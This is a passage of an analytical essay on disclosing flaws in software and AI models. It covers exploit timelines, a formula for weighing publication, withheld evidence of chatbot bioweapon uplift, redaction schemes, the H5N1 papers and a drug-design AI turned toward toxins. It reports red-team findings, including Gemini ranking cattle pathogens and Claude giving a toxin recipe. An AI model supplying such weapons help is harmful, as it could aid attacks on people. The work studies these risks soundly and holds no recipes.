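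Many recent reports say that attackers now exploit flaws almost as soon as they are public, but the figures differ enormously, mostly because people counted different things. The table gives five of these figures.

| Source | What it counts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026* | Mean time from patch to exploitation, 2025 | −7 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), American data | Mean time to the first public exploit code, for flaws published in early 2026 | About 3 hours |
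| *Certifying Ghosts*, European data | Mean time to a listing as exploited, for flaws published in early 2026 | 5 days |
| Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* | Median time from publication to known exploitation, for flaws first known to be exploited in early 2026 | 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* | Median time from disclosure to evidence of exploitation, for flaws of all ages exploited after disclosure | 298 days |

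Kutscher's figure comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. It is a mean that includes slower cases, but it is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the same measure fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. But an attack that precedes the patch often precedes the disclosure too, and in those cases publication can't have caused the attack.

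The two figures from *Certifying Ghosts* leave out slow cases. Its data stop on 1 July 2026, so any exploit recorded for a flaw published that year came no more than six months after publication. Flaws that attackers first exploit later, in 2028 for example, are missing, and the average will rise when they are added. The American series also uses the date of the first public exploit code, which is usually a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack.

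Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, found that most recorded exploitation dates are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks may have begun long before. In their own first attempt, 40% of the dates were for the publication of exploit code, which one data feed had mislabelled. They could date a patch for only 15.7% of the exploited flaws.

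These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws are never exploited. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, reports that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. His median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that attackers are getting faster. But about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly the same number as in 2024 and 2025, even though publications had risen by 45% in six months.

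*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tested whether publishing more software flaws brings more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. The firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese firms that could not use the model. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Compared with other large firms outside China, the number exploited did not change.

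Mosk calls the fall no more than suggestive, because only 13 firms had access. It probably happened because the firms found flaws before attackers did. The firms were also publishing flaws in their own products, which they could fix, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an outsider publishes a flaw that nobody has agreed to repair.

Even if few flaws attract attackers, attackers can use those few to do damage quickly. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who began building exploits four days after a security advisory about PaperCut, a program that manages printers. He broke into a victim's system less than four hours later and eventually compromised 395 organisations. Most organisations can't patch that quickly. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an annual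 report on data breaches in which the median time to finish installing patches had risen from 32 days to 43. After an emergency in October 2026 involving PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites, a security specialist told the Financial Express that the hard part was finding every place where PHP was running (*PHP flaw exposes shrinking window to patch software*, 2026).

### Three kinds of repair

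A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change a filter for every user within moments. Users don't have to install the fix, which is the slow step with ordinary software. But a new filter may block one version of a jailbreak and miss a variation, and it protects only the models the developer applies it to, as Esvelt's experience with Claude illustrates.

A flaw in an open-weight model's safeguards is harder to fix than one in ordinary downloaded software, even software that doesn't update itself, because the person who would have to install the patch is the potential attacker, who would rather keep the old copy. A web browser's user, by contrast, is the potential victim of its flaws and wants to be safe. A company that uses the model in its own product can add a filter to stop its customers from exploiting the flaw, but this doesn't affect a copy on somebody's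 computer at home. The useful defences therefore control access to whatever the attacker needs next, such as synthetic DNA or an unguarded parcel locker.

Biological weaknesses take the longest to repair. A vaccine may take years to develop, if it arrives at all, and must then be given to each person individually. Publishing details of the weakness may not help with the broad defences that Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend either, such as cleaner air.

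One discovery can include both a flaw that is quick to fix and a danger that remains. If a hosted chatbot reveals a dangerous property of a virus to a tester, the developer may be able to fix the chatbot that afternoon, but the virus will still have that property. The tester should decide separately whether to publish each finding, because an argument for publishing the chatbot's flaw doesn't justify publishing the virus's dangerous property.

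### Putting numbers in the formula

The formula from the beginning, N × p × (1 − d) × H, can show how much depends on the repair. Suppose thieves try to break into Pellbox lockers ten times a year (N = 10), 1% of attempts would succeed (p = 0.01), and no defence stops any of them (d = 0). A tester then finds either an easily fixed fault in the filter of the hosted chatbot Tansy or a hard-to-fix fault in the lockers' metal locks. The numbers are invented. The table leaves out H, the damage per break-in, because it stays the same throughout.

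| What the tester does | N | p | d | Expected break-ins per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about either fault | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Filter: publishes everything | 10 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Filter: warns without details and reports privately | 12 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Lock: publishes everything | 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Lock: warns without details | 12 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.102 |

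Publishing the details triples the thieves' chance of success in both cases. With the filter, the repair more than makes up for this, so full publication is better than silence, and a general warning with a private report is slightly better still. With the lock, full publication more than doubles the number of break-ins. The general warning is slightly worse than silence, but it would be better if it tempted one extra thief a year instead of two.

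The ranking for the filter depends on Tansy's makers taking the private report seriously. It assumes that their repair stops 60% of the successful attempts. If the repair stops fewer than half, full publication becomes the better choice. If they ignore the report, the warning leads to 0.12 break-ins a year, which is worse than saying nothing. Schneier would say that companies ignore private reports unless they expect the details to come out.

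The best choice also depends on whether thieves already know the trick. Suppose the one for the metal lock has circulated among them for years, so that p is 0.03 whatever the tester does. There are then 0.30 break-ins a year if the tester stays silent, 0.306 with a general warning and 0.24 with full publication. Full publication is best even for this fault, which is hard to fix, because it tells owners a little without telling thieves anything new.

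The table favors full publication in one respect, because it assumes that a complete recipe attracts no additional thieves while a vague warning attracts two. Setting N to 12 for both doesn't change the order. But if publishing the filter's fault attracts more than about 17 attempts a year, it becomes worse than silence, and 100 attempts lead to 0.6 break-ins, six times as many as under silence. Bilge and Dumitras's results suggest that increases of that size are possible when an attack is easy to copy.

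The case for the general warning also makes a generous assumption, that p stays at 0.01 because nobody can work out the missing details. If the warning raises p even to 0.0125, it loses its advantage over full publication for the filter. That margin is small, given that SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes how a team with an AI assistant could turn a newly published patch into a working attack in 51 minutes.

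Finally, the table assumes the repair is in place all year. If Tansy's makers took 43 days to make it, as long as the typical organisation takes to install patches, full publication would lead to about 0.088 break-ins in the first year, still slightly fewer than with silence. If they took more than two months, publication would be worse than silence. Both estimates assume that thieves spread their attempts evenly over the year, but thieves would probably hurry to use the trick before the repair arrived, in which case even 43 days could be too long.

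## How can the public believe a warning whose evidence is withheld?

A tester who reports the locker fault privately gives the makers of Tansy and Pellbox everything they need to check it. The public is told only that Tansy can help people break into Pellbox lockers, and has to decide whether to believe it. The tester may want attention or a research grant, and the makers want to keep selling their products, so people have reason to doubt both. Most of the details that would settle the question are also ones a thief would need.

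A true warning can do more harm than silence if people don't believe it. Would-be attackers still get the idea from it, and they don't need much proof to spend an evening trying it, but nobody pays for better defenses.

### The dispute of 2023

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, faced this problem on 25 July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out large biological attacks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the researchers tested whether AI systems could supply it. The systems of the time could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years there would be a substantial risk of AI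 filling in all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place.

Amodei gave these findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. He said the officials and researchers he had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Senators could therefore ask to hear the evidence, but the public had only Amodei's summary of it and his account of how others had reacted. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) introduced his testimony as a claim that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, in a sentence that omitted his timeframe of two to three years.

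Amodei used the forecast to argue for mandatory safety tests of new models, and he warned that bad actors might repurpose powerful open-source ones. Anthropic sells access to models it runs itself, so a sceptic could suspect it of wanting rules that would hurt competitors who give theirs away. This suspicion doesn't show that the tests were wrong, but people who can't see the tests have little to judge except the testers' motives.

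A blogger who writes as 1a3orn made this complaint in *Propaganda or Science*, after following every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about open-source AI. The best evidence was Anthropic's, and nobody outside the company could see the data behind it. Anthropic had said that experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, but not whether anyone had spent as long looking for the same information on the internet. The rest came from a single experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell how much the chatbot had helped.

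1a3orn wanted anyone who makes such a claim to show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making weapons. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as obtaining materials, a chatbot can remove at most 0.1% of it. A researcher could provide much of this evidence without publishing a recipe.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio agreed that none of the papers showed current models increasing the risk, but said that people in the field often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, and that their views make more sense once one allows for this. The employee conceded that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong, and nobody else can notice the mistake. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants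 new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. 1a3orn added that it should explain what would prove it wrong, and pay people who disagree with it to collaborate on the question.

No organisation is faultless in all those respects, but the specific suggestions are good and reveal nothing to an attacker. 1a3orn was less fair about what the policy paper claimed. Another commenter pointed out that the paper had explicitly not called existing models too risky, and 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models.

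The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then ran a study with the missing comparison, in which teams planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. A forum post about the study gives the result in its title, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The post notes that the chatbots still had their safeguards and one often refused to answer, so the result may not apply to models without safeguards. The result also doesn't contradict Amodei, who had called the systems of 2023 unreliable. Any disagreement between RAND and Amodei was about the future, which no experiment in 2023 could have tested.

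### The New York Times investigation

In April 2026 The New York Times gave the public more evidence, drawing on more than a dozen chatbot conversations shared by scientists who test AI systems for safety. One of them, Relman, asked the paper to leave out the pathogen, and another, Esvelt, withheld the worst of his transcripts. A third, a scientist in the Midwest, asked for anonymity because he feared for his career. He had asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped a malicious person.

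The newspaper described the conversations and printed short extracts. In one, Google's Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, estimated the economic damage from each, and called one "historically catastrophic". In another, ChatGPT declined to model the spread of biological material because the answer would be too easy to repurpose for harm, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily.

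Reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. That change makes it harder to accept fully that the answers were harmless. It doesn't prove they were dangerous, since a company may block harmless answers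 to be safe, as Sanderford said Anthropic does.

Sceptics told the newspaper that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet, and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. But he and Kuhn both worried about experienced people using AI. The sceptics could therefore be right about amateurs, and AI could still be dangerous in the hands of experts.

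The article also mentions a doctor arrested in India in August 2025 on suspicion of preparing a toxin for the Islamic State group. An investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already online. If the police are right, the case shows that would-be attackers use chatbots, but it doesn't show that he got further than he would have with an ordinary search.

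### What a reader could check

Readers can be fairly sure that the chats took place. If they were fake, the companies had good reason to say so, but they instead argued about what the chats would let someone do. Readers also know who most of the witnesses are and some of their interests. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

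Readers have little evidence of whether the advice would work. They have the opinions of two named experts on the transcripts, but don't know how many of the seven thought them dangerous. They also don't know how many conversations the scientists had to get these dozen or so, or whether a few hours with a search engine would have turned up the same material. Nor do they know which company made Relman's chatbot, so they can't ask the company about it.

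The choice of transcripts also biases the sample in two opposite directions. Scientists are more likely to show a journalist an alarming conversation than a dull one, so the sample is probably worse than a typical chat. But Esvelt withheld the most dangerous ones, so it is also milder than what he has seen. The companies' claim that the chats were harmless covers only the ones the newspaper had.

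Some of the missing facts would have helped readers a great deal and been safe to print, since they are of very little use to an attacker: the number of conversations, the share in which the chatbot refused, and the result of an honest attempt to find the same material without AI. The refusal rate should be a single figure for all the chatbots, to avoid ranking them.

### Substitutes for the details

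People who withhold the details can offer several other kinds of evidence. The table uses invented numbers to show how each would work for the parcel lockers.

| Substitute | For the lockers | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total results against a baseline | "Of 100 volunteers with Tansy, 30 opened a locker. Of 100 with a search engine, 10 did." | Tansy adds something | Whether thieves are like the volunteers |
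| A proxy task | Volunteers open a practice lock that nobody sells | Tansy helps with this kind of work, and others can repeat the test | Whether real lockers are harder |
| An example with the target removed | A transcript with the brand and the codes blacked out | The kind of help Tansy gives | Whether the advice is right, and how typical it is |
| Independent experts who see everything | Three locksmiths read the full transcript and publish their opinions | The advice looks right to people who know locks | Whether a beginner could follow it |
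| Official confirmation | The police test Tansy themselves | Someone with no product to sell got the same result | How they tested it, unless they publish that too |

Only a comparison with a baseline measures uplift. The other kinds of evidence can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but a library might give the same advice. The Times relied mainly on the third and fourth kinds. Amodei offered something that sounded like the fifth when he mentioned that officials found a briefing disquieting, but their reaction didn't confirm what the briefing said, and he was the one who reported it. Government testers can provide better evidence by examining a model themselves, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that later lets it prove it already had a document when it published the string, although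 not that the document was correct.

These substitutes work much better together than alone. Two 2026 studies compared how groups with and without AI performed on safer stand-ins for dangerous work, and their results sound contradictory.

### Novices in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials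 were harmless or low-risk, and the virus doesn't cause disease. The researchers told the volunteers what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three central tasks. Four volunteers with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. Volunteers with AI did better at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but chance could explain even that difference. Those with AI also tended to get further before failing.

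The result is too imprecise to show that AI makes no difference, though a newspaper could fairly report that it made none in this study. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This rules out a huge effect on beginners, at least with the chatbots of that summer, but an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

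The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They were beginners, so the study provides no evidence about the skilled people Kuhn and Palacios worried about. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial began almost two years after Amodei presented Anthropic's forecast in his testimony. The trial's results don't support the idea that AI could by then supply a beginner with everything that was missing, but the forecast covered another year, and the models have improved since.

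Experts did not predict these results well either. In a companion survey, specialists and successful forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both estimates were too high. This is a reason for caution about the fourth substitute in the table. An expert who reads a transcript may correctly judge the advice to be realistic but misjudge what a beginner could do with it.

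Because the tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues could publish their success criteria, analysis code and the plan they had registered before the trial, so outsiders can check the calculations. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication and approved it. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that had helped pay for the study. AI companies therefore had a say in releasing a result that suits them, although registering the plan in advance and hiding who had used AI made it much harder to steer the outcome.

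Kuhn was on that board, and Hanke was on the committee that checked which volunteers had attended enough sessions. Few people are qualified to judge this kind of work, so the same independent experts may be behind both an alarming article and a reassuring study.

### Novices at a keyboard

Zhang and colleagues studied the same generation of models on work that needs only a computer. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with chatbots. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without chatbots. The tasks came from eight sets of test problems relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

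According to the abstract, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with chatbots divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large improvement, but even with chatbots the novices got most answers wrong.

Novices using chatbots beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them.

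AI made no clear difference on one task, a virology design problem, where participants with chatbots scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method, and they suspect this removed most of the chatbots' advantage. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, much of the help chatbots would otherwise have given on this task was in finding the right source, which supports 1a3orn's insistence on asking what else people could have used.

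The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Later, the paper says that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because not mentioning a problem is different from reporting that there was none. Most readers of a warning see only the summary, and when the evidence is partly secret, a summary that slightly overstates the findings damages trust more than usual.

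An outsider can check less here than in the laboratory study. Some of the test problems are private, which keeps sensitive questions out of circulation and stops people from looking up the answers, so readers have to trust that the problems resemble dangerous work. The control group could also have cheated, although the researchers tracked chatbot use on their own platform. Most of the people doing written tasks were also paid by the hour, so they had nothing to gain from a higher score.

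The two studies are compatible. Chatbots helped beginners answer questions about biology but helped them much less with laboratory work. The widely quoted finding that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists comes from a test of written questions about laboratory problems, so it is evidence about answering questions, like the study by Zhang and colleagues. Someone who hears only that figure will expect far more from a beginner with a chatbot than Hong and colleagues found.

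### What law and secrecy keep out of sight

Bengio and colleagues warn that merely publishing the results of a study on how AI helps with weapons may inadvertently break the same laws and treaties that push researchers towards proxy tasks. Much of the relevant data is also classified, especially on how governments use AI. The public debate therefore relies on less direct evidence, because the most direct evidence is either illegal to produce or secret.

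The evidence that remains public is uneven. The first edition of the same survey, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties was confidential. An update that October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), said that the evidence was limited and contested, and that many studies had been neither peer reviewed nor independently replicated. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that evaluators report their results in varying detail and usually test one AI tool at a time, whereas an attacker could use several. They could not say whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the danger.

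In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This is a sensible precaution, but the public can easily mistake it for a finding that the models would provide such help. "We could not rule it out" may mean that the test results were worrying, or that the tests were too weak to show anything.

### Which results reach the public

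Even if every published result is honest, the choice of what to publish can mislead. Suppose Tansy doesn't help thieves at all, and 20 teams test whether it does. At the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one team will find an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, the public will hear that Tansy is dangerous.

Now suppose that Tansy doubles a thief's odds of success, and that each of the 20 studies has the laboratory trial's 36% chance of detecting this. About 13 will find no significant effect. Tansy's makers could publish those 13, all of them competent and truthful, and withhold the other seven.

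The timing of publication has a similar effect. When Bengio and colleagues surveyed the evidence in February 2026, they cited Anthropic's own test of its model Claude Opus 4 for substantial help with proxy tasks. They mentioned that results were not yet available from another study, which had funding from the Frontier Model Forum. This was apparently the trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out the same month and found no significant difference. Anyone who read only the survey would have missed the largest laboratory experiment on the question.

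Newspapers also filter what the public hears, because a story about students with chatbots failing to make a virus is less tempting to run than an alarming one. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines such as "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy" and complained that a glance at them suggests any malicious person can now obtain a sophisticated biological weapon.

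An AI company may want people both to take the technology seriously and to trust its own version of it. Anthropic's chief executive has described biology as the area of AI risk that worries him most, while its safety staff told the Times that the particular chats from its own product were not dangerous. Both statements may be sincere, but they are also what one would expect from a company with those two interests.

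Registering tests in advance would help with most of this. A developer or laboratory could announce which tests it will run, what it will compare, and which results would count as worrying. Afterwards it could publish the results or explain why it is withholding them. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the announcement, and the public could at least count the missing results.

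## What is removed from a redacted publication, and does removing it work?

A developer that publishes a report on a test of its model has to decide what to leave out. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme for biological tests goes through the possible contents of such a report item by item. The Forum's members are the companies that would follow the scheme, so keeping a given item secret might protect them rather than the public.

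### The Forum's tiers

The public tier includes the research question, the main findings, the general design of the test, how much biology the participants knew, how the testers calculated the results and the study's weaknesses. If the test was a benchmark, a standard set of questions for AI systems, the report should also print one example question, with anything hazardous (such as the name of a virus) blacked out.

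Trusted networks also receive the full threat model (a detailed account of how someone could do the harm), except for the gravest threats, where they see little of it. They also learn how the testers enhanced the AI system, for example by giving it extra tools. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the enhancements made public. The Forum didn't find enough agreement for that, but suggests that testers could at least publish the number of hours they spent.

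A redacted publication leaves out specific flaws in the model, the data that made it better at biology, and private sets of test questions. Only those responsible for safeguards (the developer and sometimes a government agency) receive these details.

Eight of the 18 items, including the model's name and the main findings, can change tier depending on the result. The invented trial, in which 30 of 100 volunteers opened a parcel locker with the chatbot Tansy and 10 of 100 did so with a search engine, can illustrate this. The Forum wrote its tiers for biology, but they fit this example well enough.

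| Part of the evaluation | Tier | Who would be worse off if it came out? |
|---|---|---|
| The question: does Tansy help beginners open lockers? | Public | Nobody |
| The volunteers: 200 adults who had never picked a lock | Public | Nobody |
| The result: 30 against 10 | Public, unless it points to a flaw that thieves could exploit | Mostly Tansy's makers |
| The name "Tansy" | Public, because anyone can already use it, unless the trial found a serious flaw | Tansy's makers, and perhaps people with parcels in lockers |
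| How a gang would choose a locker, empty it and sell the contents | Trusted networks | People with parcels in lockers |
| The extra tools the testers gave Tansy | Trusted networks, with the hours spent made public | People with parcels in lockers |
| The messages that get past Tansy's filter | Private | People with parcels in lockers |
| The locksmiths' manuals in Tansy's training data | Private | Tansy's makers, especially if they never paid for the manuals |

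The last row is the most suspicious. The Forum cites "proprietary concerns" as one reason for keeping training data private, and it lets testers withhold methods and test questions on the same grounds. A company may well be entitled to its trade secrets, but they have nothing to do with stopping thieves, and a reader who finds a gap in the report can't tell which reason applied. A company could largely solve this by stating the reason for each gap, though it would still decide for itself whether a result was hazardous enough to hide.

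The Forum says that testers may share a specific flaw more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever by not fixing it. But this deadline is rather weak, because sharing more widely needn't mean telling the public. Elsewhere the Forum says that findings which point to an exploitable flaw should stay out of public reports until someone has fixed it, and it sets no time limit on that. For an open-weight model, the deadline can instead be too short, since the flaw may be just as useful to attackers after 12 months as it was at the start.

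Some experts want, with good reason, more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the testers didn't find the ability, their report contains less hazardous information, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the testers looked hard enough. The developer also benefits from concluding that the ability is absent, even if that is wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who are Forum grantees, was more open than the Forum's scheme requires, since the scheme would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. The same openness about a result the companies disliked would be more reassuring.

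### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued publicly about redaction long before chatbots could discuss viruses. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method and sent his paper to Nature.

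The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers that autumn and, in December 2011, recommended publishing them in redacted form. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted to tell the world that H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, but withhold the details that would let others make such a virus. Besides terrorism, the board feared that the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses and that one of them would have an accident, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

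The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the American government set up a way to give the missing parts to scientists who needed them. The government had no such system. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that American policy since 1985 had offered little between open publication and classification.

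In February 2012, 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization discussed how hard it would be to quickly create a system for sharing the redacted details under the laws of many countries. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose papers were under discussion.

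The board met again at the end of March and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. Fouchier and Kawaoka had clarified their results, and the majority now thought that the mutations in the papers did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful medical information. The lack of a sharing system was not the board's main reason.

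The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that it would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly contagious strain before it spread. All the experts had the full text, a chance to question the author and a classified briefing, but they still disagreed about whether the details were dangerous. This suggests that experts can't always identify the dangerous parts of a paper by reading it.

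Even the majority did not want to publish everything. Fouchier had told the board some details that were not in his paper, and CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that the majority wanted them kept out. The final advice was therefore still a redaction, though a much narrower one.

The journals never printed the heavily redacted versions, so nobody learned whether the redactions would have worked. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists other famous disputes in which editors and reviewers also eventually chose to publish: the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, similar experiments on H7N1 bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended that someone develop criteria for when to redact a method.

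### A redaction that hid a mistake

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known case in which a journal published a paper without its crucial part. In 2013, researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin worked against. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no antitoxin.

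Withholding the sequence helped to prolong a false alarm, because few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim without it. The case had seemed ideal for redaction, since no defence was known and the missing part was a specific piece of data. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than its discoverers had thought and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to find out how dangerous something is.

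Sharing the samples with other laboratories was enough to correct the mistake, so the episode doesn't show that the researchers should have published the sequence. The correction might have come sooner if they had planned to share the samples from the start.

### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

The best-known redacted warning about AI concerns chemistry. A Swiss security conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to explain how someone might misuse its technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's researchers took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it favour them. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new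 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than any of these.

The company's researchers published the general idea, the time it took, the number of molecules and a chart comparing predicted toxicity. They withheld the molecules and the details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see the details of the method. In a later blog post, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, they said that the journal and the reviewers had asked them to remove much of what they had included, and that they found it hard to say enough without being "super vague". They never made or tested any of the molecules, or checked whether anyone could make the new ones.

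von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that nearly everyone in the field already knew that such a program could work in reverse. He also thought the threat very remote. A weapon has to be practical to manufacture, store and use, which the program did not consider, and anyone wicked enough to want a nerve agent can choose an old one that is quite lethal enough. His fear was that alarming headlines would produce regulations that hindered chemists and stopped no one. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes for Science, was similarly doubtful that anyone needed new agents, according to The Japan Times (2022).

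The claim that everyone knew is the least convincing of these objections. Urbina and his co-authors had decades of experience in the field, and wrote that the idea had never struck them before the invitation. Presumably the step is obvious to any chemist who asks the question, but few had asked. In that case the most hazardous thing in the paper was the idea itself, and redaction could not have removed it without also removing the warning.

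If the critics are right that terrorists have no use for new nerve agents, the list of molecules would have helped them little. Withholding it was still sensible because readers lost little by it. A drug company can understand the warning and put controls on its own software without seeing the molecules.

The redaction made it harder for readers to judge how worried to be. Nobody outside the project could check the paper's most newsworthy claim, that the new molecules might be deadlier than VX. A drug designer on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, suspected that few of them would be much stronger than the best existing agents, because such programs become unreliable when they move far from known molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes the sensible view that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone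 could redirect the program but left open whether the new molecules were really that toxic.

### Can AI fill in the gaps?

A redaction is useful only while readers can't work out the missing part themselves, and in software they often can. A patch is a kind of redacted disclosure because it shows where a flaw was but not how to exploit it. An AI assistant can quickly help someone work out the rest, as in the case SC Media described. There are fewer direct tests of this in biology and chemistry, partly because a good test requires a secret that the AI system has never seen.

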